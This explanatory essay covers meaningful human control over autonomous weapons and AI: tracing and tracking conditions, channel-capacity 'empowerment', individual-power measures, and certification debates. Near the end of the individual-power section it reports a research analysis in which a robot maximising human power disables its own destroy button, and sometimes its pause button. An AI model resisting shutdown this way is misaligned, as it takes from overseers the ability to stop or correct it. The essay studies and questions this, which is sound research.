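The idea of tracing comes from cases in which a person is responsible for something done while incapable of responsible action. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk to respond to any reason. We still hold him responsible because the crash traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. It would not trace back to a choice of his if somebody had drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes.

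The driver's case involves one person at two times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend tracing to several people and to machines that contribute to the result. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already traced responsibility from one person to another in a well-known case. In it, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and threatens to have all of them shot if he refuses. Kamm traced responsibility for the threat to the captain, who created the choice, rather than to Jim.

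A collision avoidance system can steer an aircraft out of danger, and pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. Suppose a pilot cannot prevent a collision because the system blocks the action he should take. Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that a pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, whether the equipment will allow him to meet his obligations. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility traces back to that omission. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty through no fault of his, responsibility may trace to them instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible for the system's users.

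The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, to whose moral understanding its behaviour can lead back. That person must meet two requirements at the same time:

- They understand, or are in the position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- They understand, or are in the position to understand, that other people may with good reason react to them morally, for example by blaming them, for what the system does, given the role they hold.

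The phrase "in the position to understand" covers a commander who had the manual, the training and the time to learn what the drone could do, but chose not to. It also departs from Fischer and Ravizza, who held that a person must see himself as responsible in order to be responsible, and admitted that this was among the most contentious parts of their view. On their theory, a commander who sincerely regarded the drone's actions as none of his doing would not be responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording suits an army better, because a commander cannot escape responsibility simply by failing to see that he has it.

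They did not always keep to this wording. They also made stronger demands, writing that a weapon may be out of control if commanders lack a sense of owning its actions because of poor training, and that tracing requires people who are motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The lazy commander could have understood the drone, but he wasn't motivated to and didn't, so whether it is under control depends on which wording applies. The weaker wording seems right for deciding whether he deserves blame, and the stronger one for deciding whether anybody is likely to stop the drone before it hits something.

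Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also merged tracing and ownership, which are separate in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. There, tracing explains why the drunk driver is responsible although he could not respond to reasons at the wheel, and ownership explains why Judith isn't responsible although she could respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required the merged condition in addition to tracking, so a commander who knowingly launches an erratic drone into a town may resemble the drunk driver. The drone is not under meaningful human control because it does not track the relevant reasons, but the commander is plainly responsible for what it does. Losing meaningful human control therefore need not produce a responsibility gap.

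### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can control something from a distance in space and time, with machinery in between. Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, similarly says that people can have meaningful human control without being in operational control. But Calvert (2025) thinks the concept still lacks explicit guidelines for applying it.

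But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected Roorda's conclusion that good use of existing targeting procedures is enough, because a procedure that requires commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they can. They cited Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous drone: how accurate it is compared with a human-operated weapon, whether it can comply with the law on the particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and how well its operators had trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could do all this in current conditions.

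They also thought, in 2018, that Asaro and Sharkey were right that the robots of the day could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to an unstructured battlefield. In the radar case, the drone over the district fails the tracking condition however carefully the commander planned, because it would dive at the radar whether or not there were children beside it. On this account, the drone is not out of control because a human decision is missing. A drone that reliably recognised the school and broke off its attack could meet the condition, though Asaro would still object to it.

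### Control by changing the surroundings

Engineers can help a system meet the tracking condition by changing its surroundings instead of the system itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. If a city built separate lanes so that such cars never met cyclists or pedestrians, the car would arguably be under meaningful human control, even with the same software.

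This follows from how counterfactual conditionals work. The car would still respond badly if a cyclist appeared in front of it. The separate lane makes that situation more remote, because more about the world would have to be different for it to occur. Cook's limits on time and geography work the same way. The protection depends entirely on the barrier, though, because the car is no better at avoiding a child who climbs the fence.

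The condition's requirements also depend on the machine's job. A car has to obey traffic law and perhaps some unwritten conventions of the road, but not the law of war. A care robot should respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot in a shop. An engineer therefore can't establish that a machine is under meaningful human control by examining the machine alone.

### The unlawful commander

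Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined a commander whose weapon cannot comply with the law of war. She knows this but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage, and she succeeds. They concluded that the weapon was under meaningful human control. It responded to her reasons, even though they were bad, and to the features of the battlefield that she wanted it to respond to. She also understood what it would do and that others would hold her responsible.

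The conclusion sensibly separates control from good conduct. A murderer with a rifle controls the rifle. It would also be perverse if a commander could defend herself by pointing out that her weapon could not spare civilians, when that inability made the attack a crime.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. The lives of the civilians are surely relevant, and the weapon did not respond to them. Counting it as under control requires treating the commander's motivating reasons as the relevant ones and setting aside the normative reasons against the attack. On the same reading, an engineer could certify a weapon for sale as long as it did whatever its owner wanted.

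Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may not have needed to go this far. They wanted to hold the commander responsible, and could have done so through tracing alone, as with the drunk driver. They could have said that her weapon was not under meaningful human control and that she was guilty of using it in that condition. But a deliberate and successful attack would then count as a failure of control, which sounds odd in ordinary English.

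### When the knowledge is in the wrong place

In another of their cases, nobody intends harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits in detail, but they don't feel responsible for how it is used because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. The organisation as a whole has the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but no individual has both the technical knowledge and the awareness of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that this arguably creates a responsibility gap.

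In this case, a responsibility gap opens even though the makers understand the weapon and accurately predict its failures, because that information never reaches the people who launch it. Matthias worried about a different source of the gap, learning machines that even their makers could not predict.

Whether this is a gap depends again on how we read "in the position to understand". If the programmers wrote a clear warning and the commanders left it unread, the commanders were in a position to understand the weapon and may be to blame. The same may be true of programmers who could easily have realised that nobody would explain the limits to the users. The case for a gap is strongest if both groups did everything their roles required and the organisation had given nobody the job of connecting them.

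Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore wanted training and licensing that would teach users how a system works and what they are responsible for. They also called for research into whether people can in practice do what a system requires of them. A rule making the commander liable would not be enough, because the commander would understand no more than before.

### Does the extension to systems work?

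The argument depends on treating a weapon and the people around it as one mechanism, so it matters where the mechanism ends. Fischer and Ravizza conceded that they had no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart and relied on what seems natural. That is tolerable for one person, since ordinary deliberation differs fairly clearly from deliberation that a surgeon has tampered with. For an organisation, several answers seem natural. In the radar case, the mechanism could be the drone alone, which does not respond to the school, or it could include the targeting staff, who would have refused to launch the drone if the radar had been in the schoolyard that morning.

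A defender can reply that the larger mechanism fails too, because it could not respond to the school after launch, when the response was needed. This seems right for the radar case. The verdict is less clear for an air force that withdraws the drone a month after it hits a school. The air force has responded to a moral reason and may protect other schools, but it responded too late for the children in this one. Anyone applying the tracking condition has to specify how quickly the system must respond, and guidance control offers little help with that, because it was a theory of individual actions.

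People can also recognise a reason they have never considered before and change their minds, which most machines can't do. A drone that avoids schools usually does so because a designer recognised the reason in advance and built in a response. The system then responds only to reasons that somebody foresaw, unless its software can interpret situations nobody prepared it for or a person can still intervene. This is a weaker kind of responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza had in mind. It may be enough on a fenced road, where surprises are rare, but it is much less likely to be enough in a war.

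The most serious difficulty is that the original theory concerns one person, who has the reasons, acts and owns the mechanism. If that person has guidance control, there is no doubt about who is responsible. In the extended theory, different people can fill these roles. A self-driving car might follow a legislature's reasons by obeying traffic law, and be traceable to an engineer who understands both the car and her own responsibility for it, while the passenger may not understand the car at all. The tracking and tracing conditions could both hold, and it would still be unclear whether the engineer, the legislature or the passenger is responsible for a particular crash.

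Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipated this. They held that whether someone is in control also depends on that person's position in a recognised structure of social and legal duties, and that meaningful human control requires, among other things, a suitable system of rules. In the case of the crash, who answers for it would have to depend mostly on those rules.

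## The view that control is the capacity to influence what happens

Anyone who applies the tracking condition has to decide which human reasons are relevant, and people disagree about that. Some artificial intelligence researchers leave reasons out. They treat a person's control as how much the person's actions can affect what happens next, whether or not the person uses that influence. A driver who lets the car steer itself for an hour still has control in this sense, as long as turning the wheel would turn the car.

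Researchers studying animals and robots first made this idea precise. They were not trying to settle when a commander is to blame for a strike. Others have since applied their measure to people, partly because they worry that automated decisions could gradually take power away from humans.

### Channel capacity

The measure comes from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In the simplest case, a sender chooses a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y, which may differ from X because of noise. A channel is the set of probabilities p(y|x) that the receiver gets y when the sender chooses x.

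Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and two bits is the uncertainty about which of four equally likely things will happen. In general, the uncertainty about Y, called its entropy, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over everything the receiver might get. For n equally likely results, this comes to log₂ n. Learning which signal the sender chose usually removes some of the uncertainty about Y. The amount it removes is the mutual information:

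I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X.

Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the channel. A sender who always chooses the same signal conveys nothing, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes the effect of habit by taking the highest mutual information that the sender could achieve, however often they chose each signal:

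C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

A telephone line therefore has the same capacity when nobody is talking.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire applied this to action. They treated what an agent does as the signal sent, and what the agent later senses as the signal received. An agent here is anything that acts and senses, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. If Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses once it has carried them out, then its empowerment is

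E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all distributions p(aⁿ)

Suppose a control panel has four buttons, and each reliably produces a different result. Someone who knows which button was pressed also knows the result, so H(S|A) is zero and the empowerment is the highest possible entropy of the results. Pressing the buttons equally often makes the four results equally likely, which maximizes the entropy at log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

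If an engineer rewires the panel so that two of the four buttons do the same thing, pressing all four equally often produces the shared result half the time and gives 1.5 bits. Pressing each of the identical buttons half as often as each of the others makes the three results equally likely and gives the maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The panel therefore gives as much control as one with three buttons.

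Noise also reduces empowerment. Suppose a two-way switch does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time. If both settings are used equally often, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the setting still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A fault rate of 10% therefore removes nearly half the control. At 50%, the empowerment would be zero because the result would no longer depend on the switch.

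When there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, described an agent that can move in four directions or stay put in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the most cramped starting position, where it could reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the most open one, where it could reach about 46.

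The definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, they will never know that they have this control. Salge and colleagues reported that an agent able to push a box had more empowerment near the box than away from it, but only if it could sense where the box was. On this definition, an operator who never learns where a missile lands would have no empowerment over where it lands.

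That seems wrong for questions of responsibility, but it is easy to change. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper on groups of agents, uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. An analyst could choose to count whether the missile hits a building, even if the operator can't see it. But somebody then has to decide which outcomes matter and how far ahead to look.

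### Why count options?

People often want options without knowing what they will use them for. Salge and colleagues observed that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Klyubin and colleagues noted that strategy in the board game Othello improved once players realised that having more moves available usually helps. They suggested that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in the bank are valuable partly because they provide options.

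Empowerment is useful as a measure of human control over machines because an engineer can calculate it without knowing what anyone wants, using only a model of what would follow from each action. It is measured in bits, so the engineer can compare two cockpit designs and say that one gives the pilot half a bit more empowerment than the other.

The measure can also detect a loss of control before any harm occurs. Suppose the commander of the drone that circles for six hours looking for a radar can call off the attack by radio. If the link is perfect, the commander has 1 bit of empowerment over whether the drone strikes. If an enemy jams the link so that only half of the abort commands arrive, empowerment falls to log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits, and if the link fails completely, it falls to zero. Either drop could occur while the radar is still in its empty field and the drone has harmed nobody.

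A log of past missions might not reveal the failure, because it can't show what an abort command does if the commander has never called off an attack. Salge and colleagues therefore defined empowerment in terms of interventions. Under their definition, the analyst has to know what would happen if someone set the action freely, not just which actions and results have usually occurred together, so in practice somebody has to test the abort command.

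But the person who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on also has 1 bit of empowerment each time, as much as the commander with a perfect link. The formula doesn't account for whether the person understands the choice or has any reason for making it.

Empowerment also has technical limits. If the agent can reach every square of the maze from every other, its empowerment is the same everywhere and no longer shows which positions are better. Salge and colleagues called this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-powerful agents see no useful differences between situations. The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method as requiring too much computation to use on a robot while it operates, and proposes a faster one.

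### Machines that protect a person's options

An agent can maximise its own empowerment, but *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes, in part, that a robot could also try to keep a person's empowerment high. The three laws are the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. A robot that follows them needs to know what counts as harm, which is hard to program. But an injured or trapped person can usually do less, so a robot that protected people's empowerment would often avoid harming them without having a definition of harm.

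Salge and Polani presented small proof-of-principle scenarios covering the robot's self-preservation, the protection of its human partner and its response to human actions. The approach did not require the robot to understand human language or conventions. The scenarios are good evidence that the proposal is precise enough to program, but weak evidence about how such a robot would behave in a home.

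Later researchers often replaced channel capacity with something easier to calculate. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reviews this work. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed adding human empowerment to the reward that an assistant learns to maximise, but they implemented a substitute, the diversity of reachable final states. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a similar substitute in 2022 to train agents to preserve one another's choices. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants to maximise a learned estimate of how much a person's actions influence future states, without inferring what the person wanted. Success with a substitute supports the general idea of preserving options, but it doesn't show that maximising channel capacity would work equally well.

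A machine can also reduce people's control by behaving unpredictably. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately. In its simulations, agents that maximised their own empowerment therefore learned to avoid collisions without being told to.

Helping one person can harm another, because some situations resemble a zero-sum game, in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of computer-generated environments. The people were simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real workplace, but they show that the problem is not a rare accident of one badly designed test.

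### Individual power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham object that empowerment isn't clearly connected to people's ability to attain goals. Empowerment sets an upper limit on how much events can reveal about a person's goal, but an assistant that maximises it might give someone a board of useless toggles instead of the means to get anything they want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham therefore propose a different measure, individual power, which covers a wide range of goals a person might have without requiring anyone to guess which of them the person actually has.

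They represent a goal g as the set of states of the world in which it is satisfied. For each goal, they calculate an attainment probability C(g), which answers the question of how likely the person would be to attain g if they pursued it:

- If g is already satisfied, C(g) = 1.
- If everything has ended and g is not satisfied, C(g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(g) is γ times the expected value of C(g) at the next step.

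The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and makes goals count for less if they take longer to attain. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a C(g) of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Heitzig and Potham then combine the goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours reliable attainment. Suppose there are four possible goals, none yet satisfied, and ignore the discount. If the person could attain any of them for certain, the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits, the same as the empowerment from four working buttons. If they could attain each only half the time and ζ is 2, each goal contributes a quarter, so the sum is 1 and their power is 0 bits, the same as if they could attain just one goal for certain.

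The two measures give different values for the noisy switch. Whether a person wants the switch on or off, they succeed 90% of the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so the person's power is log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.53 bits.

### What the axioms require

Heitzig and Potham derived much of this from axioms. Six axioms govern C(g). Among other things, they require C(g) to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and to rise if the prospects at the next step improve. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledged choosing the simplest for practical reasons.

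The axioms for combining goals are stricter. The main ones have these effects:

- Only the attainment probabilities matter, whatever the goals are about, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with an axiom that lets people compare two situations while ignoring any goal that is equally attainable in both, this forces the formula to add up a separate contribution from each goal.
- Moving some attainment probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Discounting every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Together these force each contribution to be proportional to C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
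- If a person's situation consists of two parts that don't affect each other, their power is the sum of their power in each part. This forces the logarithm.

The axioms don't settle the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham preferred 2 because it puts two opposite cases equally far from zero. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits. If each outcome instead has a probability of one quarter whatever the person does, setting ζ to 2 gives −2 bits. They interpret the first case as one in which the person has all the power and the second as one in which nature does. A designer who cared more about reliability could reasonably choose a higher value.

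The preference for reliability is open to dispute. If one person has a 50% chance of getting food and a 50% chance of getting medicine, and another has a 90% chance of food and a 10% chance of medicine, then with ζ at 2 the second person has more power, since 0.81 + 0.01 is greater than 0.25 + 0.25. This ranking makes sense if either one would meet the person's needs, but much less sense if the person is ill.

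The measure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the goals. If each of a hundred ringtones counts as a separate goal while stopping an attack counts as one, a phone may seem to provide much more power than an abort button. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that some goals have many more variations than others, so the list of goals can distort the measure or invite manipulation. They suggested making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the need for a separate list, but someone still has to decide how finely to describe the states.

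They address the problem of bystanders by giving the most weight to people with the least power, and a parameter sets how strongly to do this. If it is 2, no gain to three people who have 1 bit of power each can make up for taking a fourth person from 1 bit to zero.

An AI system that tried to increase human power might still resist some forms of control. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use it too often or to lose too much power while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham thought it unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. But people who can never get rid of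 a machine have lost a kind of control that many would want to keep, however helpful the machine is.

### People who can't use the capacity they have

The owner of a safe with a six-digit code has 1 bit of empowerment over whether the door opens. A burglar who doesn't know the code and has one attempt also has 1 bit, because empowerment is a maximum over every sequence of keys the burglar could press, and one of those sequences is the code.

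Salge and colleagues partly solve this problem with a version of empowerment for an agent that doesn't know what state the world is in. It averages each action's effects over all the states the agent can't tell apart. If the burglar considers all million codes equally likely, the burglar's empowerment on this version is almost zero. Empowerment measured this way is never higher than that of someone who knows the state.

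That accounts for missing information but not for limited reasoning ability. A person with five possible moves at each step has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. Even someone who knows every rule of the system could be unable to work out which sequence has the effect they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the choice of actions that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a situation, "not a model of what the human will do".

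Individual power can take account of these limits, because its attainment probabilities depend on a model of how people actually behave. Heitzig and Potham used a common model in which people usually choose the best option but sometimes choose a worse one. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With ζ at 2, longer menus have the following effects:

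| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as options are added, but individual power peaks at 19 options and then falls. In general, the peak is at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. In this example, e^β is about 20.

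This is a clear improvement on empowerment, but the recommended menu is still too long for some purposes. With 19 options, the person picks the wrong one nearly half the time. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing films, but not for choosing targets. Raising ζ to 10 would shrink the same person's best menu to two options, and they would choose correctly about 95% of the time. The right exponent therefore seems to depend on how bad a mistake would be, which the formula does not include.

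The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to check its instructions. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, but has a 10% chance of making a mistake each time they give an order or answer a request to confirm it. If the confirmation fails, they start again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, asking for confirmation once raises the attainment probability from about 89% to 96%. Asking twice would lower it slightly, because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment is calculated as if people always made the best possible use of their options.

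Heitzig and Potham also suggest a more detailed model, in which people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation, and can deliberate better in some situations than in others. A robot using this model would have an incentive to bring about situations in which people think more clearly. But if the model is wrong, the robot will misjudge how much power people have. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might adopt convenient but inaccurate models, which would lead to "wishful thinking" about the people it is supposed to help.

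There is little evidence yet about how well this works in practice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) drew encouraging conclusions from a learning experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, but stressed the need to test it with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

The C-RAM gun, whose operator has half a second to veto a shot, shows why such tests matter. If a veto always works when given in time, the operator has 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose, however, that operators who want to stop a shot succeed only one time in ten, while those who want the gun to fire always succeed. With ζ at 2, the operator's individual power is log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and an engineer could find the real rate only by watching operators try to stop shots.

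## The view that control is the wrong thing to require

Some critics of meaningful human control think governments should ask for weapons that make fewer mistakes instead. If the operators of a C-RAM gun hardly ever manage to stop a wrong shot, the army could give them a better display or an earlier warning, but it could also stop relying on them and buy a better gun. Other critics complain that governments have agreed only on a phrase, or argue that the responsibility gap, the usual reason for demanding control, is harmless or doesn't exist.

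### One phrase, several demands

In the law journal article *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all endorse the principle. State X requires an informed person to approve every action a weapon takes. State Y requires only that someone can watch the weapon and veto what it does. State Z thinks that people exercised enough control when they wrote the program. In the radar case, State X would not let the drone dive until somebody had looked at the schoolyard, while State Z could sign the same treaty and keep launching the drone as before. Crootof cited a report that an American delegate to the 2014 UN talks had implied something close to State Z's view.

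The meaning has also shifted among people on the same side. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, reports that an early paper used the phrase almost as a definition of the weapons to be ruled out. One of the contributors later said that it meant processes and rules, not physical control over weapons. People can also disagree about which humans should have control. The engineer who chose the drone's training images, the commander who launched it and the government that allowed such drones over populated districts each controlled something different.

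Roff and Moyes would not be embarrassed by the vagueness of the term, since they described meaningful human control as a space for negotiation. Crootof also saw some advantage in vagueness. States find it easier to agree that everyone has a right to life than to agree on abortion or capital punishment, so they adopt the principle first and argue about the details afterwards. The law on weapons already contains such vague rules. For example, it forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Campaigners argued that this rule already covered anti-personnel landmines, but the United States replied that it did not cover "smart" mines, which destroy themselves or switch off after a time.

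The landmine example is less encouraging than it looks, though, because most states ended that argument only by writing a separate treaty in 1997 that banned anti-personnel mines by name, and the United States never joined it. The talks on autonomous weapons have been stuck at the argument stage for years. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observed that states had endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but had agreed on nothing further. According to *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, from the European Society of International Law, the African Group told the UN experts that the substance and standards of human control matter and that its name does not.

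The complaint is largely right about the diplomacy, but it has much less force against anyone who has defined meaningful human control. Even if the tracking and tracing conditions are mistaken or hard to apply, a state that accepted them would be accepting specific requirements.

Spelling out the demand, however, risks making it too strict. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed conditions in 2014 that closely resemble Sharkey's, including full awareness of the target area and a quick way to call off the attack. Crootof, following Horowitz and Scharre, pointed out that soldiers have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. She also described a commander who must choose between a precision-guided missile and a bomber with a crew.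 The missile is often safer for the crew and, because it is accurate, for civilians. A rule that favoured the bomber because it kept a human closer to the target could get more people killed.

Her remedy is to put the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution first, and to have states reject any reading of meaningful human control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. This is sensible when both groups benefit from the same weapon, but it gives no guidance when a weapon protects the soldiers who launch it and endangers the civilians who live under it, as is roughly the case with the drone over the district.

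In a related objection, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that requiring human control over every individual attack is a "ban in disguise", because no weapon that selects its own targets without supervision could meet the requirement, not even the anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the requirement as modest, but not to Human Rights Watch, which, as Wood acknowledges, has said openly that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants.

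### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, doubts that people in combat have much control to preserve. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she described two disasters in which people made the decisions. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the colleague on board who was talking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In May 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade using coordinates supplied by the CIA, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away.

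A defender of meaningful human control can say that nobody in these cases had it, since both the F-15 pilots and the bomber's crew lacked accurate information about the target. Cummings would probably agree, because she thinks that time pressure, stress and incomplete information will keep producing such errors, and that asking people to make life-and-death decisions in these conditions is "very far from meaningful human control". Researchers can measure how well human overseers perform, but her two cases are enough to show that having a trained person make the final decision does not guarantee a good one.

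Cummings drew different conclusions for fixed and moving targets. Staff can spend days or weeks deciding whether to strike a fixed target such as a warehouse. A Tomahawk cruise missile can then hit it from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres, and Cummings considered the missile much better at this than a tired pilot under fire. On her account, the remaining mistakes come from people who choose the wrong target or enter it incorrectly. She therefore concluded that the most meaningful human control is the final approval of the target.

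She wanted humans to keep identifying moving targets, at least for the time being. She cited an image-recognition program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their usual positions but made mistakes when they were in unusual ones, such as a bus lying on its side. Battlefields are full of damaged vehicles lying at odd angles. She was describing the technology as it stood in 2019, and she expected it to improve eventually.

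Cummings proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in two layers. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. The manufacturer and the military certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target significantly better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it can respond to unexpected events and respect the rules of engagement. If a weapon could pass that test, she thought militaries would be obliged to use it. She admitted that nobody yet knew how to run the test, because engineers could not predict when a vision program would misidentify something.

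This is a serious alternative, but it is closer to the tracking condition than its different name suggests. A weapon that keeps hitting schools fails both standards. The main difference is that an examiner applying Cummings's comparison has to find out how often the weapon makes mistakes, while one applying the tracking condition has to find out what it would do if the circumstances were different. A program like the husky classifier could do well in the comparison even if it tracked only snow. A military that took unexpected events seriously would have to test for this, and would then be testing for much of what Wood thinks the tracking condition wrongly requires.

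Wood objects that people control many things that do not respond to their moral reasons. Suppose someone sets an office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill unless the room is warmer. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's illness, but the person who set it still controls it and has simply been careless. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and uses it recklessly.

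Wood seems right about how people ordinarily use the word "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they apply tracking to people and equipment together, and that the forgetful person is the part that failed to respond. But this makes tracking a test of how well the whole arrangement performs, and a person could pass Wood's test for control while the arrangement fails tracking. The reply to Cummings therefore has a drawback, since tracking can cover her concern with performance only because it already requires more than a person's control of a machine.

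Certification does not remove the need for tracing either. When a weapon hits the wrong target, investigators will want to know who certified it, what that person understood about its limits and whether they knew they would have to answer for it. Cummings apparently wants this accountability too, since she called for an end to the American policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield. Ending that policy would matter little if the only aim were for weapons to perform well in tests.

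But tracing responsibility to a certifier can be difficult. Cummings wrote that the line of accountability in the embassy bombing was quite clear, but her account mentions an intelligence agency, faulty maps and a flawed review, none of which is a person. People had also tested the Patriot before its mistakes in 2003. A tester who certifies a weapon years before a war may understand it thoroughly without knowing anything about the district where somebody will launch it.

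A certificate is most useful if it states what the weapon cannot do. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are indoors. If the commander knows only that the weapon is "certified", he or she may trust it near tractors. Even with a useful certificate, the commander must make a judgement before every launch, so the certificate supports human control but cannot replace it.

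### Whether there is a gap to close

The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich (2019) rejects this premise and suggests that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In the radar case, the drone would not have harmed anyone if the commander had left it on the ground.

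Himmelreich's argument is a good reply to the claim that nobody could be responsible, but it is an odd reason to give up on control, because it closes the responsibility gap by finding control that others had overlooked. Deciding whether a weapon is used is also not always enough for blame, since someone who fires whenever a light comes on also decides whether to use it. The commander's responsibility also depends on what they knew, or should have known, about radars, districts and six-hour flights.

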